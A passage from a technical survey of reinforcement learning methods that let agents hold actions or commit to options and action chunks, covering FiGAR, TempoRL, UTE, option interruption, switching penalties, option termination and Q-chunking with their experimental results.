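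1. The network gives a probability for each action and, separately, for each duration.
2. The agent draws one of each and holds the action for that long.
3. It estimates the advantage of this combination and makes both the action and the duration more likely if the advantage is positive, or less likely if it is negative.

Sharma and colleagues added FiGAR to A3C, a policy gradient method, and scored higher than plain A3C in 26 of 33 Atari games. In Seaquest the score rose from 2,800 to 18,077. In Road Runner it fell from 59,540 to 22,907, and in Name This Game from 12,101 to 1,753. Each agent again trained for 100 million decisions, so the agent that held its actions longer got more playing time.

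FiGAR beat the ordinary method on three of five simulated robot tasks. In two of those three, its final policy chose a new action on almost every step, so repeating actions can't be why that policy did better. In the third, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, FiGAR held each action for 28 steps on average, and the return rose from −162 to 947. In a car-racing game, FiGAR completed all 20 laps and earned about nine times as much reward as the ordinary method.

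FiGAR draws the duration independently of the action. Suppose that in some state the two good choices are climbing for 20 steps and firing for one step. If the agent gives each action and each duration a probability of one half, it will fire for 20 steps a quarter of the time.

### Choosing the action first

*TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by choosing the action first. The agent picks action a using its ordinary values Q(s, a). A second value function, Q(s, k | a), then estimates the value of holding that action for each duration k, counting the rewards during the hold and the value of the state where it ends, as for any option. The agent chooses the duration with the highest estimate.

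An agent can also learn from the shorter holds within each hold. A ten-step hold contains ten one-step holds, nine two-step holds, and so on down to one ten-step hold, for a total of 10 × 11/2 = 55. Short durations therefore still get the most data.

TempoRL ranks actions by their one-step values, so the gaps between actions' values are as small as in ordinary Q-learning. Its gains must come from something else, such as broader exploration or a faster spread of reward information.

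The first tests used small grids where the agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. With durations of up to 7 steps, TempoRL was about 12 times faster than Q-learning at learning to reach the goal every time. Both agents began by acting entirely at random and reduced the randomness over 10,000 episodes. When they instead chose a random action 10% of the time throughout, the difference almost disappeared. Both then scored 0.99 on Biedenkapp and colleagues' measure of learning speed, which is the average reward over training on a scale where 1 is best.

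Late in training on the cliff grid, TempoRL began making more decisions again because several durations had reached the same value and the agent chose among them at random. Sabbioni and colleagues' result gives reason to expect such ties.

With neural networks, the benefit depended on the task. In Mountain Car, where the agent must rock a car out of a valley, TempoRL raised the learning score from 0.50 to 0.64. A well-tuned agent with two durations per action, like the one from 2016, reached 0.60. In Lunar Lander, TempoRL scored 0.88 against 0.83 for plain DQN, and it learned to choose on nearly every step. In Pendulum, where a long hold easily overshoots the balancing point, the plain method scored highest, at 0.92. TempoRL scored between 0.88 and 0.90 for every maximum duration, while FiGAR fell from 0.76 with a maximum of 2 steps to 0.24 with a maximum of 20.

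On Atari, one TempoRL step lasted four frames and a hold could last up to ten steps, or two-thirds of a second. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, TempoRL averaged close to 34 crossings and DQN about 25. In Q\*bert, TempoRL learned more slowly than DQN for the first million steps, while it was learning which durations were useful, but later overtook DQN. In Ms. Pac-Man, both agents ended with the same score, but TempoRL made about a third fewer decisions.

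### Learning about every duration from one hold

Sabbioni and colleagues' agent uses each hold to learn about durations both shorter and longer than that hold. It keeps a value, Q(s, a, k), for each action a and duration k in state s. Suppose the agent moves right for three steps, from s₀ to s₃, and the longest allowed hold is eight steps.

For a duration the agent has completed, it adds up the rewards and then uses the best value available in the state it reached:

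Q(s₀, right, 3) ← r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a′, k′), over all actions a′ and durations k′

For a longer duration, it fills in the missing part with its own estimate of continuing the same action:

Q(s₀, right, 8) ← r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q(s₃, right, 5)

Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping. In practice, the agent moves each value only part of the way towards its target. The three steps contain six holds of one to three steps, and the agent uses each hold to update the value of its own duration and every longer one, making 44 updates in total. Because these updates all share the same three rewards, they provide far less information than 44 independent samples would.

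The combined rule is the All-Persistence Bellman operator. Sabbioni and colleagues proved that each exact application reduces the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the correct values for every duration.

They also tested the rule without exploration by giving their method and Q-learning samples of every action in every state of a 6 × 6 grid. Their method's largest error shrank faster than Q-learning's, although it had six times as many values to learn, and even its one-step values improved faster. This is fairly direct evidence that long holds can speed up learning by spreading reward information.

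In Mountain Car, the neural network version found the best solution, while DQN and TempoRL did not. Without the bootstrapping rule for longer durations, it did only about as well as TempoRL. It learned faster than DQN on five of six Atari games, and the bootstrapping rule improved its results on all six.

The exception was Seaquest, where DQN clearly won. Sabbioni and colleagues suggest that holding the fire button kept the agent in one place, shooting at nothing. Yet the 2016 network and FiGAR made some of their largest gains in the same game, perhaps partly because the agent with longer holds got more game time in both of those comparisons.

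Raising the maximum duration from 8 to 16 steps made results worse in the two grids with many obstacles, where a long hold was more likely to end in a hole or against a wall.

### Why long holds can look too good

TempoRL picks the duration with the highest estimated value, but the estimates for long holds are the least reliable. Suppose the agent estimates that an action is worth 5.0 if held for one step and 5.3 if held for eight. The longer hold can't be worth more, so at least one estimate is wrong, probably the one for eight steps, which is based on less data. An agent that always picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to hold actions for too long.

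Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Uncertainty-Aware Temporally-Extended Actions*, add a measure of uncertainty to TempoRL. Their method, UTE, trains several value estimates for each duration on different samples of the agent's experience. It then picks the duration with the highest

μ + λσ

where μ is the average of the estimates and σ is their standard deviation. A negative λ makes the agent cautious, while a positive one makes it try uncertain durations. If σ is 0.1 for the one-step hold and 0.6 for the eight-step hold, then λ = −1 gives scores of 4.9 and 4.7, so the agent holds for one step. With λ = 0 or above, it holds for eight.

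Lee and colleagues tested the method on two lava grid layouts from the TempoRL experiments. They used neural networks, whereas Biedenkapp and colleagues had stored a separate value for every cell, and they trained for 3,000 episodes instead of 10,000. The table gives learning scores when exploration decreases steadily over training.

| Grid | How the agent stores values | Without durations | TempoRL | UTE |
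|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Table | 0.75 | 0.97 | – |
| Bridge | Neural network | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| ZigZag | Table | 0.57 | 0.92 | – |
| ZigZag | Neural network | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

With neural networks, TempoRL did worse than an agent that couldn't choose durations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values, which lead TempoRL to repeat bad actions. UTE also uses several real rewards when it updates its action values, which may account for some of its lead over TempoRL. But caution helped too, since UTE's results improved as λ became more negative.

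Less caution is sometimes better. The setting λ = +2 worked best in a chain of states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, where the agent has to keep moving right to find the large reward and nothing dangerous lies on the way. With 70 states, UTE scored 0.19 and TempoRL 0.05.

UTE can also adjust λ as it learns, using a bandit algorithm. The algorithm tries several settings and comes to favor those that bring the most reward. On Atari, this was somewhat slower than using the best λ for each game, but it still beat the other methods. Agents that always held each action for four steps on top of the usual frame skip, or 16 frames in all, failed to learn most of the games.

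### When a fixed duration does as well

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also tried to have the agent learn how long to hold each action in the soccer task, where a defender with k = 32 had learned far better than one with k = 1. Neither adding longer action sequences to the defender's choices nor penalizing it for switching helped appreciably. They then combined FiGAR's idea with Sarsa, letting the defender choose one of its four actions and hold it for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps. This defender improved with training, but after 50,000 episodes it still performed much worse than the one with a fixed k = 32.

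A simpler approach worked better. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picked one k, which the defender used throughout. Each k had its own learner, which retained what it learned from earlier episodes but shared nothing with the others. The bandit soon came to pick k = 31 most often. It also picked 81 and 151 fairly often, because learners with these long holds reached their best performance quickly, even though their best was lower.

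This bandit compares only a few numbers, one for each k, and gets the result of a whole episode each time it tries one, while FiGAR with Sarsa has to learn 28 values in every state. The bandit finds a duration that suits the task but can't shorten it in a dangerous moment.

In their 2026 study of Street Fighter II, Nguyen and colleagues also let agents choose how long to hold each action. Against the scripted opponent from training, an agent that learned to choose among seven durations from 4 to 16 frames won 83% of 100 games. An agent that picked among the same durations at random won 80%, a difference too small to tell the two apart. An agent that held every action for 16 frames, which the learning agent could also have done, won all 100. When the researchers replaced one of the seven durations with 32 frames, the learning agent also won every game.

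The learning agents mostly picked long durations, regardless of their remaining health or distance from the opponent. They also kept repeating the same few moves, a strategy that had already won games for the agent with a fixed 60-frame hold. Long holds made this strategy easier to learn. After further training against new opponents, the agent still relied on a single move, but the move changed with the opponent.

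Against 11 characters they hadn't met in training, the agents that chose their durations won 22% to 25% of games on average, compared with 7% to 14% for agents with fixed durations. But the agent with random durations between 4 and 16 frames won 33%, so choosing durations to suit the situation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Varied timing during training may have mattered more, though 20 games per opponent are too few to be sure.

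### A promise made in advance

In all of these methods, the agent sets the duration before the hold begins. *Select before Act* (Nie, Fu and Gao, 2025) classes FiGAR, TempoRL and UTE as open-loop methods because the agent has to repeat the action for the full number of steps it predicted. The duration depends on the state the agent saw when it chose, but not on anything that happens during the hold.

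The agent can still allow for surprises on average. If enemies often appear in some part of a game, long holds there will bring less reward, and the agent can learn to choose shorter ones. But a surprise is still more likely to occur during a longer hold. If the chance is 1% on each frame, a surprise will occur during about 4% of four-frame holds and 26% of 30-frame holds.

An agent can make up for this by predicting what will happen when the environment is regular. Sharma and colleagues report that their Freeway agent waited for a car to pass and then crossed with long holds, narrowly missing the other cars. The cars move so predictably that the agent could judge in advance when the road would be clear. For less predictable environments, they write that an agent must be able to stop a repetition it has started, which FiGAR cannot do. Sabbioni and colleagues suggest the same remedy for Seaquest.

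## Can a commitment be broken off when something changes?

An agent can check at each step whether another choice now looks better, and break off its commitment if so. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that switching this way never does harm if the agent knows the exact value of each choice.

Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing option o from state s until it ends and then choosing options as usual. Let V(s) be the value of choosing a new option in s straight away. The interruption theorem covers an agent that may end its option early in any state where

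Q(s, o) < V(s)

From every starting state, this agent's expected return is at least as high as that of an agent that always finishes its options. It is strictly higher wherever the agent has some chance of interrupting its next option. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent may interrupt only its first option. Runs without an interruption go exactly as before. In the other runs, the agent gives up Q(s, o) and gets V(s), which is higher, so its expected return can't fall.
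2. The same argument then applies to the second option, the third and so on. Repeating it covers an agent that may interrupt every option.

The agent doesn't have to interrupt every time the theorem allows it, so it can check less often. The theorem covers held actions too, because it allows options that depend on how many steps have passed. Partway through a hold, the agent compares the value of finishing the remaining steps with the value of choosing again.

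### Cutting corners

Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task with seven landmarks. The agent moved 0.01 units per step and received a reward of −1 for each step. Each option took the agent straight to one landmark and could start only within a certain distance of it. The best route that visited each chosen landmark took 600 steps. When the agent could switch to the next landmark as soon as that looked better, it cut the corners and took 474 steps. The best possible route took 425, so interruption removed almost three-quarters of the extra steps.

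In a second task, the agent had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to rest at 1, and the other brought it to rest at 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. Without interruption, the agent had to brake almost completely at 1 and speed up again, and the task took over 200 steps. With interruption, the task took 121 steps.

These gains require little computation. The agent has already worked out the values of its options, so it only has to compare them while acting. Even an agent that switches at every step can benefit from long options, because planning with them can find good values sooner.

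In *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) extended the theorem to agents that maximize average reward per step, without discounting. They tested it in a version of the four-room grid where the agent had to reach the goal repeatedly, using only options that walk to hallways. Since the goal wasn't in a hallway, an agent that finished its options had to walk to a nearby hallway and then rely on random moves. With interruption, it could abandon a walk when it passed next to the goal, and it earned reward at a higher rate.

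### Checking brings the noise back

The theorem assumes exact values, but a learning agent has only estimates. Every check is another chance for an error to reverse a ranking.

Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor with an exit ten steps away at each end. Each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the agent has one option for walking to each exit. If it commits to either option, it gets out in ten steps. Reconsidering the choice along the way does no harm if the values are exact, because after one step to the left, the left exit is 9 steps away and the right exit is 11, so the agent keeps going left.

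Suppose that each estimated value has a new, normally distributed error at every step, with a standard deviation of 5. After its first step, the agent reverses direction 39% of the time. It may reverse several times before one exit is clearly closer, and it needs 14.2 steps on average to get out. Committing avoids these reversals because the agent never has to compare the exits while they are almost equally far away.

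Interruption can also narrow the action gap again. Suppose a bad action loses 0.02 points per step, so holding it for five steps loses about 0.10. The theorem uses the values of options that run to their end, so the gap is still about 0.10 at the start of a hold. But if the agent then learns new values that account for interruption, the gap shrinks back to 0.02, because the agent can drop the bad action after one step.

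### A penalty for switching

One remedy is to let the agent switch only if the other choice looks better by some margin. In the corridor, a margin of 10 reduces the average walk from 14.2 steps to 10.3, but it also makes the agent slower to respond to real changes. Even with exact values, the agent would keep walking toward its exit if that exit suddenly became eight steps further away than the other one.

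Mladenov and colleagues build the margin into the agent's goal. They proposed this as a more flexible alternative to holding actions for a fixed time, since a rare event can make one action much better than the others while the agent is still in the middle of a hold. Their agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − T if aₜ differs from aₜ₋₁, otherwise rₜ )

where T is an artificial penalty for switching. The agent's state now has to include its last action, because the penalty depends on it. The agent keeps repeating an action until the total benefit of switching exceeds T.

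The penalty's effect on the gap depends on what the agent is already doing. Suppose the right action always earns 0.02 more per step than the wrong one, and γ is 0.99. Switching permanently to the right action is then worth 0.02/(1−γ) = 2 points. The table shows how far ahead the right action is in value.

| Penalty T | Agent is taking the right action | Agent is taking the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
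| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

With T = 1, leaving the right action and coming back incurs two penalties, so moderate errors will almost never make the agent leave. If the agent is taking the wrong action, it may need a few steps to switch to the right one, but then it stays there. With T = 3, the penalty is larger than the benefit of switching, so the agent never corrects its mistake.

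Theorem 3 of Mladenov and colleagues limits the loss from the penalty in problems with two actions. Let κ be the number of steps after which the loss from not switching can reach T, if the current action gets worse and the other gets better as fast as the smoothness constant L allows. Then

T = 2L(γ + 2γ² + … + κγ^κ)

and the best policy under the penalty loses less than 2κL/(1−γ). This is the limit for holding every action for k steps, with κ in place of k. When κ is small, T is roughly κ²L, so a penalty four times as large about doubles the possible delay. If γ is 0.99 and T is more than 19,800L, the loss may never reach T, so κ doesn't exist and the theorem sets no limit.

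Theorem 4 concerns the action gap. If a state's one-step gap is at least

(1 + 1/(1−γ)) × 2κL

then its gap under the penalty is at least 2T. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 5, T is about 29L. The theorem therefore requires a gap of 1,010L and guarantees one of only 58L. This problem isn't limited to κ = 5. At γ = 0.99, the required gap is always more than three times T, so the guaranteed gap of 2T is smaller than the one the state already had. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a penalty widens the gap, although the table shows that it can.

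In the Choc-Kale experiments, Mladenov and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 2 and 3. The gains were modest, and agents with too large a penalty did worse than agents with none. Different training data can't explain these gains, though it could explain the gains from holding. The wider-gap explanation fits them, but the last action may also have helped by serving as memory, because it carried some information about earlier noisy observations.

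Penalizing Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues' soccer defender for switching actions did not appreciably help it, perhaps because it still had to decide at every step. If long holds helped mainly by reducing the number of decisions or improving exploration, a penalty would be a poor substitute for them.

### Why learned options shrink

So far, a person has designed the options. An agent can also learn them, including when each should end, but learned options often shrink until each lasts only one step.

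The option-critic method, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows why. It learns the options' policies and their termination probabilities together, by making small adjustments that increase the expected return. For the termination probability β(s, o), the direction of the adjustment depends on

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

The learning rule lowers β when the current option is better than choosing again, so the option lasts longer, and raises β when the option is worse. The interruption theorem uses the same comparison.

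If an agent always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals that value. A(s, o) is then zero for the best option and negative for all the others, so nothing lowers the termination probability β. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that noise makes this worse, because another option can look better by chance. Since single actions are enough to achieve the best possible return, maximizing reward alone gives the agent no reason to keep its options long.

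Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, assume that choosing an option takes computation, while carrying it out takes almost none. They therefore subtract a deliberation cost η from the agent's reward each time an option ends. If an option always ends after one step, the penalty is η per step. If it continues with probability 0.9 at each step, the penalty is about 0.11η per step with γ = 0.99. The learning rule replaces A(s, o) with A(s, o) + η, so the termination probability β goes up only where the option is more than η worse than choosing again. Harb and colleagues note that this margin can also allow for errors in the value estimates.

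In tests on four Atari games, the termination probability β quickly rose to 100% without the cost. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, agents trained with the cost kept their options for long stretches and ended them mainly at intersections. The table gives final scores for the version that counts only the next cost when adjusting β.

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
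|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A penalty of 0.02 gave the best scores in all four games. A penalty of 0.03 lowered them, especially in Breakout, where the agent did worse than with no penalty. A second version, which counts all future penalties, was less predictable, with scores in Hero ranging from 0 to 19,745 depending on η. The published scores for A3C, the method without options that both versions build on, are higher than any in the table for Asterix, Breakout and Hero. Those scores come from games with different starting positions, so the comparison is rough, but the results don't show that learned options beat having no options.

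### Ending where the outcome is predictable

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid the noisy comparison by leaving reward out of the termination rule. The options' policies still learn from reward, but each option learns to end in a predictable state. The measure of predictability is the entropy of the option's final state, which is zero if the option always ends in the same state and 2 bits if it ends equally often in each of four states.

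To reduce the entropy, the agent learns a model of where each option ends from each starting point. It then raises the termination probability in states where the option often ends and lowers it elsewhere. The entropy would be zero if the option always ended in the same state, whichever state that was, but in a small test the method tended to settle on the state that the option visited most often.

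One experiment compared this method with the deliberation cost in the four-room grid, where the goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes. The part of the agent that chose among options was given the goal's location, but the options themselves were not. Options mostly ended in small areas of the grid with the new method, whereas with a deliberation cost they tended to end either everywhere or nowhere. The agent also learned faster with the new method, on average across the settings tested.

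The researchers also gave a planner various sets of four options along with the single moves, and measured the quality of its plans over the first ten rounds of computation. Sets whose options ended more predictably generally produced better plans.

An option trained this way ends only at a particular place, even if something urgent happens on the way. The agent can still interrupt it, since the interruption theorem applies to any set of options, but it has to compare noisy values again to decide whether to interrupt.

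### Acting with long options, learning about short ones

Some benefits of long options arise while the agent collects data, and some costs arise only when it uses what it has learned. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates two termination probabilities. ζ determines when options end during training, and β determines when they end in the behavior whose values the agent learns.

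Suppose the agent is following option o and reaches state s′. Its method, Q(β), values that state as

(1−β) Q(s′, o) + β V(s′)

as if the option had ended there with probability β, even though the agent in fact continues. Later rewards from the same run still count, but with a reduced weight, because an agent that had ended the option might have done something else. At each step, the weight shrinks by the factor

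1 − β + βμ(o | s)

where μ(o | s) is the probability of choosing o again. If the agent would certainly choose o again, nothing is lost. If it picks among four options at random and β is 0.5, the factor is 0.625, and after five steps the later rewards count for only about a tenth.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed set of options, a higher β never lowers the value of the solution if the agent always picks the best option. They add that more decisions mean more chances for error during learning, so they expect an intermediate β to do best in complex tasks.

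Their experiments mostly agree. In one grid, each of four options moved the agent all the way to an edge, where small cliffs carried a penalty. The agent could use the options to reach the goal in the fewest possible steps, but only by moving along the cliffs. Only Q(β) learned to avoid doing so, and it did better with a higher β. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, training with longer options improved the results drastically. Intermediate values of β were best overall, though β = 1 was slightly better by the end.

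A simpler method did about as well in Pinball. It learned the values of complete options and ended them early only during testing, much like the agents in the interruption theorem. This may suit noisy tasks, because the agent keeps the wider gaps between the values of complete options. Q(β) with β = 1 keeps the exploration that long options provide and some of the faster spread of reward information, but it learns the values of one-step choices, which have small gaps between them.

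### Holding an action until the state changes

An agent can also decide when to stop without comparing values at all. Park, Kim and Kim, in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, have the policy choose an action and a radius d. The agent then holds the action as long as

distance(current state, state where it chose the action) ≤ d

The distance is the average difference across all state features, such as positions and speeds, once these are rescaled to similar ranges. If a gust of wind pushes a robot off course, its state leaves the safe region and the agent chooses again at once. Noise in the value estimates can't end a hold, because the agent doesn't use them to decide when to end it.

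The method is for policy gradient algorithms, which have their own problem when the time step δt is short. Park and colleagues prove that the variance of the basic gradient estimate grows at least in proportion to 1/δt if the environment stays random even when the agent's random choices are fixed. Holding actions reduces the number of decisions, but a duration set in advance doesn't help if the agent may have to react at any moment.

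In the paper's example, an alarm sounds at a random moment. The agent must switch it off almost immediately, and is heavily penalized for pressing the switch too early. If the allowed delay is a hundredth of a second, an agent that fixes its durations in advance must choose again at least every hundredth of a second until the alarm sounds. As the allowed delay shrinks to zero, the variance of this agent's gradient grows without limit. An agent with a safe region can hold its action until the alarm changes the state, and the variance stays at 2.

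The researchers tested safe action repetition on eight simulated robot tasks, with time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds and eight runs per setting. Ordinary policy gradient methods failed at the shorter steps. Safe action repetition mostly kept its performance, and often did best at the shortest step. On most tasks it also beat Deep Advantage Updating, which chooses an action at every step, and it made about 17.6 times fewer decisions at the shortest step.

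The comparison with durations fixed in advance is more relevant here. The researchers compared safe action repetition with a version of FiGAR adapted to choose durations in seconds. Without disturbances, safe action repetition did about as well or better on most tasks. Its lead often became much larger when they added random pushes or noise in the actions. In the pole-balancing task, the agent learned to choose large regions at low speeds and small ones at high speeds, where a late correction is more likely to let the pole fall.

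The method needs a distance that reflects which changes matter. In a state with 100 features, an alarm that changes one feature by 2 units moves the average by only 0.02, the same as if every feature had drifted by 0.02. Park and colleagues warn that their distance may not work for images, and in a game like Breakout the ball covers only a few pixels. The agent also can't react to changes it doesn't observe. For such cases, Park and colleagues propose a variant that adds the time since the last choice to the distance, so a hold eventually ends even if nothing seems to have changed.

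## What happens when a policy commits to a whole sequence of actions?

Robot policies now commonly commit to a sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of holding a single action. In half a second, a chunk can slow a robot arm down, turn the wrist and close the gripper, while a held action only repeats one command. Choosing a chunk is also harder, because 15 actions for an arm with seven joints require 105 numbers, while a single action requires seven.

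A policy can, for example, predict 15 actions, execute only the first six, then observe again and predict 15 new ones. Its responsiveness depends only on the number of actions it executes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading robot policies execute as much as half a second to a second of movement between observations.

### Valuing a whole chunk

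Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, introduced Q-chunking, which learns first from recordings and then from practice. Its critic, the network that estimates values, takes a state and a whole chunk as input. After a chunk of k actions, the update is

Q(s₀, a₁…aₖ) ← r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏQ(sₖ, next chunk)

When a policy commits to a sequence of k actions, each update carries reward information back k steps. An agent that estimates the value of single actions can also add up k observed rewards, but it may then lower its estimate for the wrong action. Suppose a recording shows an arm reaching correctly for a cube and then dropping it. An update that credits all the rewards to the first action lowers the value of the reach, even if the current policy would never drop the cube. Q-chunking values the whole sequence, so it lowers only the value of "reach,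 then drop".

The agent can't compare every possible chunk, so it trains a second network to imitate the recordings, samples several chunks from this network and executes the one with the highest value. This keeps the agent's movements similar to those in the recordings.

Li and colleagues tested chunks of five actions on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards. The agents trained for a million steps on recordings and another million with practice. The table gives the final success rates of three agents, which each picked the best of several imitated samples.

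| Agent | All 25 tasks | Three cubes | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, one real reward per update | 63% | 23% | 12% |
| Single actions, several real rewards per update | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chunks | 86% | 64% | 73% |

Using several real rewards made the single-action agent worse, but in Nachum and colleagues' experiments, the same change was nearly enough for such an agent to match a hierarchy. Attributing rewards to the wrong actions could explain the difference, so this result doesn't rule out that chunks help by spreading reward information faster.

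Chunks also changed how the agent explored. Early in training on one of the three-cube tasks, the gripper paused less often and reached more varied positions than with single actions. But the agent needs some guide to which chunks are sensible. Giving chunks to an agent that didn't imitate the recordings lowered its overall success rate from 67% to 61%.

A wider action gap is a less likely explanation. If the agent can choose any chunk, the second-best one may differ from the best only in its last action, which lowers its value by just γᵏ⁻¹ times a one-step gap. When an action is held, by contrast, a wrong choice lasts for all k steps. In practice, though, the agent compares a small sample of chunks that probably differ in most of their actions, so the gaps between them can be wider.

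On the three-cube tasks, a related version of Q-chunking did best with 10 actions per chunk. With 25, it learned faster at first but ended up performing worse, and with 50, it never succeeded. The researchers suspect that very long chunks either make the agent too slow to react or are too hard for the network to predict.

### Long chunks for learning, short ones for acting

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) addresses both problems by giving the critic and the policy different chunk lengths. The critic might estimate the value of chunks of 25 actions while the policy chooses only the first five actions, or only the first. The idea resembles the earlier work on options that end at different times in training and in use.

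The policy now needs values for short chunks, which the long-chunk critic can't provide, so a second critic estimates how much a short chunk is worth if the best available actions follow it. Suppose the recordings contain three continuations of the same opening, with values of 4, 6 and 9. Their average is 6.3, but the agent can choose the best continuation, so the estimate should be close to 9. The training rule therefore penalizes estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. With a nine-to-one weighting, the estimate is 8.3.

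The researchers tested the method on six sets of difficult tasks, in which agents learned to reach goals from recordings alone. The table gives average success rates over ten runs. "Cut short" means the policy predicted a full chunk but executed only its first part.

| Task | Single actions, one reward | Single actions, several rewards | Whole chunks | Chunks cut short | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
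| Three cubes | 47% | 93% | 20% | 27% | 98% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 27% | 35% | 40% | 92% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 9% | 0% | 3% | 34% |
| Humanoid maze | 0% | 95% | 48% | 80% | 92% |
| Smaller puzzle | 19% | 93% | 20% | 33% | 96% |
| Larger puzzle | 19% | 91% | 28% | 33% | 83% |

Observing again after fewer actions helped on every task, most of all in the maze. Decoupling helped much more on most tasks, but a single-action agent that used several real rewards in each update came close to the decoupled agent on four of the six tasks and did better on two of them. On those four tasks, most of the improvement seems to come from looking many steps ahead in each update. The long-chunk critic made a large difference only on the tasks with four or eight cubes.

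### When recordings give a chunk the wrong value

Q-chunking avoids blaming one action for the results of another, but its value estimates are correct only if the recorded actions didn't depend on what happened during the chunk. Recordings of a person who reacts to what they see while acting don't meet this condition.

Suppose a ball drops to the left 99% of the time and to the right 1% of the time. Catching it earns 1 point on the left and 2 on the right. A human operator waits one step, sees where the ball is going and always catches it. In the recordings, "wait, then go left" always earned 1 and "wait, then go right" always earned 2, so the critic prefers going right. But an agent that commits to this chunk before the ball drops will catch it only 1% of the time, averaging 0.02 points, compared with 0.99 if it had committed to going left.

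Li and colleagues define two conditions for how well recorded actions work when an agent replays them without looking. The weak condition holds if replaying the recorded chunks in their usual proportions leads to nearly the same mix of outcomes as in the recordings. The strong condition requires this of each chunk separately. The ball recordings nearly meet the weak condition, because replaying them changes the outcome only about 2% of the time. They fail the strong one badly, because "wait, then go right" almost always fails when the agent replays it without looking.

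The weak condition limits the error in the estimated value of imitating the recordings, but not the loss of an agent that picks the chunk with the highest value. The strong condition limits that loss too. If replaying any chunk changes the probabilities of its outcomes by at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

3ε / ((1−γ)(1−γᵏ))

The theorem also requires that the recordings include the chunks an optimal policy would produce, and that this policy's own data meet the strong condition. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 61 points out of a possible 100 at k = 5, and 14 at k = 25. Longer chunks have the better limit only if ε stays the same, but ε will probably grow with k because more unexpected things can happen during a longer chunk.

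Executing only the first action solves the ball problem. Both chunks begin with waiting, so the agent waits, sees the ball and then picks the right direction. But the critic's estimate at the start is still too high, at 2 points, when even an agent that watches can expect only 1.01. If the agent could walk away at the start for 1.5 points, it would wrongly stay. Li and colleagues therefore prove that executing only the first action is close to optimal under a different condition. This condition limits how much outcomes vary after the same first action within each source of data, and after the same chunk across all sources.

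### Changing the chunk length with the state

A robot arm can safely follow a long chunk while moving through empty space, but it needs to react when it touches an object. In May 2026, two groups published methods that choose the chunk length in each state. In *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026) train a critic for each of several lengths. They argue that the agent can't simply pick the chunk with the highest value.

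If there is no reward during a chunk of k actions, its value is γᵏ times the value of the state where it ends. Suppose the only reward is 1 point, 100 steps away, and γ is 0.99. The current state is worth 0.366. After five good steps, the state is worth 0.385, which multiplied by 0.99⁵ is again 0.366. With exact values, a good five-step chunk has the same value as a good single step. But if the critic can't distinguish these states and gives them all a value of 0.366, a five-step chunk appears to be worth only 0.348 and a 16-step chunk 0.312, so the agent always picks the shortest chunk.

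Even perfect estimates wouldn't help, because committing for longer can't raise the optimal value, as Sabbioni and colleagues proved for held actions.

Dividing each value by γᵏ removes the discount but leaves another problem. Far from any reward, all the later states have nearly the same small value, so errors in the estimates determine the choice. Gireesh and colleagues instead compare each chunk with what the recorded behavior usually achieves over the same length:

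score = (Qₖ(s, chunk) − Vₖ(s)) / γᵏ

Suppose the best single action is worth 0.50 against a baseline of 0.49, and the best 16-step chunk is worth 0.46 against a baseline of 0.40. The single action has the higher value, but each option is scored by how far it exceeds its baseline. The chunk scores 0.07 and the single action 0.01, so the agent commits for 16 steps. Long chunks may score higher just because good and bad ones have had more time to diverge, so the method also rescales the scores within each length. In one example, the agent used 16-step chunks in free space and single actions during contact. The paper reports state-of-the-art success rates on two sets of robot tasks.

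*Adaptive Action Chunking via Multi-Chunk Q Value Estimation* (Shin, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compares the raw values of different chunk lengths. One network takes a chunk, usually of ten actions, and estimates the value of executing the first action, the first two, and so on up to the whole chunk. The agent is more likely to pick a length with a higher value. Because all the candidates come from the same chunk, differences in value reflect only their length.

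These are the values of the agent's actual policy, not the optimal one. The actual policy includes some randomness each time it chooses, which can make the robot jitter, so a longer chunk can have a higher value. This avoids part of the objection from Gireesh and colleagues, but the differences in value between lengths can be tiny. If two lengths have values of −50.0 and −50.1, the agent picks the better one only 52% of the time. Shin and colleagues report very small differences in their maze example, so the chosen length may depend largely on chance. Their method still beat fixed lengths across 34 tasks.

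### Repetition and chunks compared

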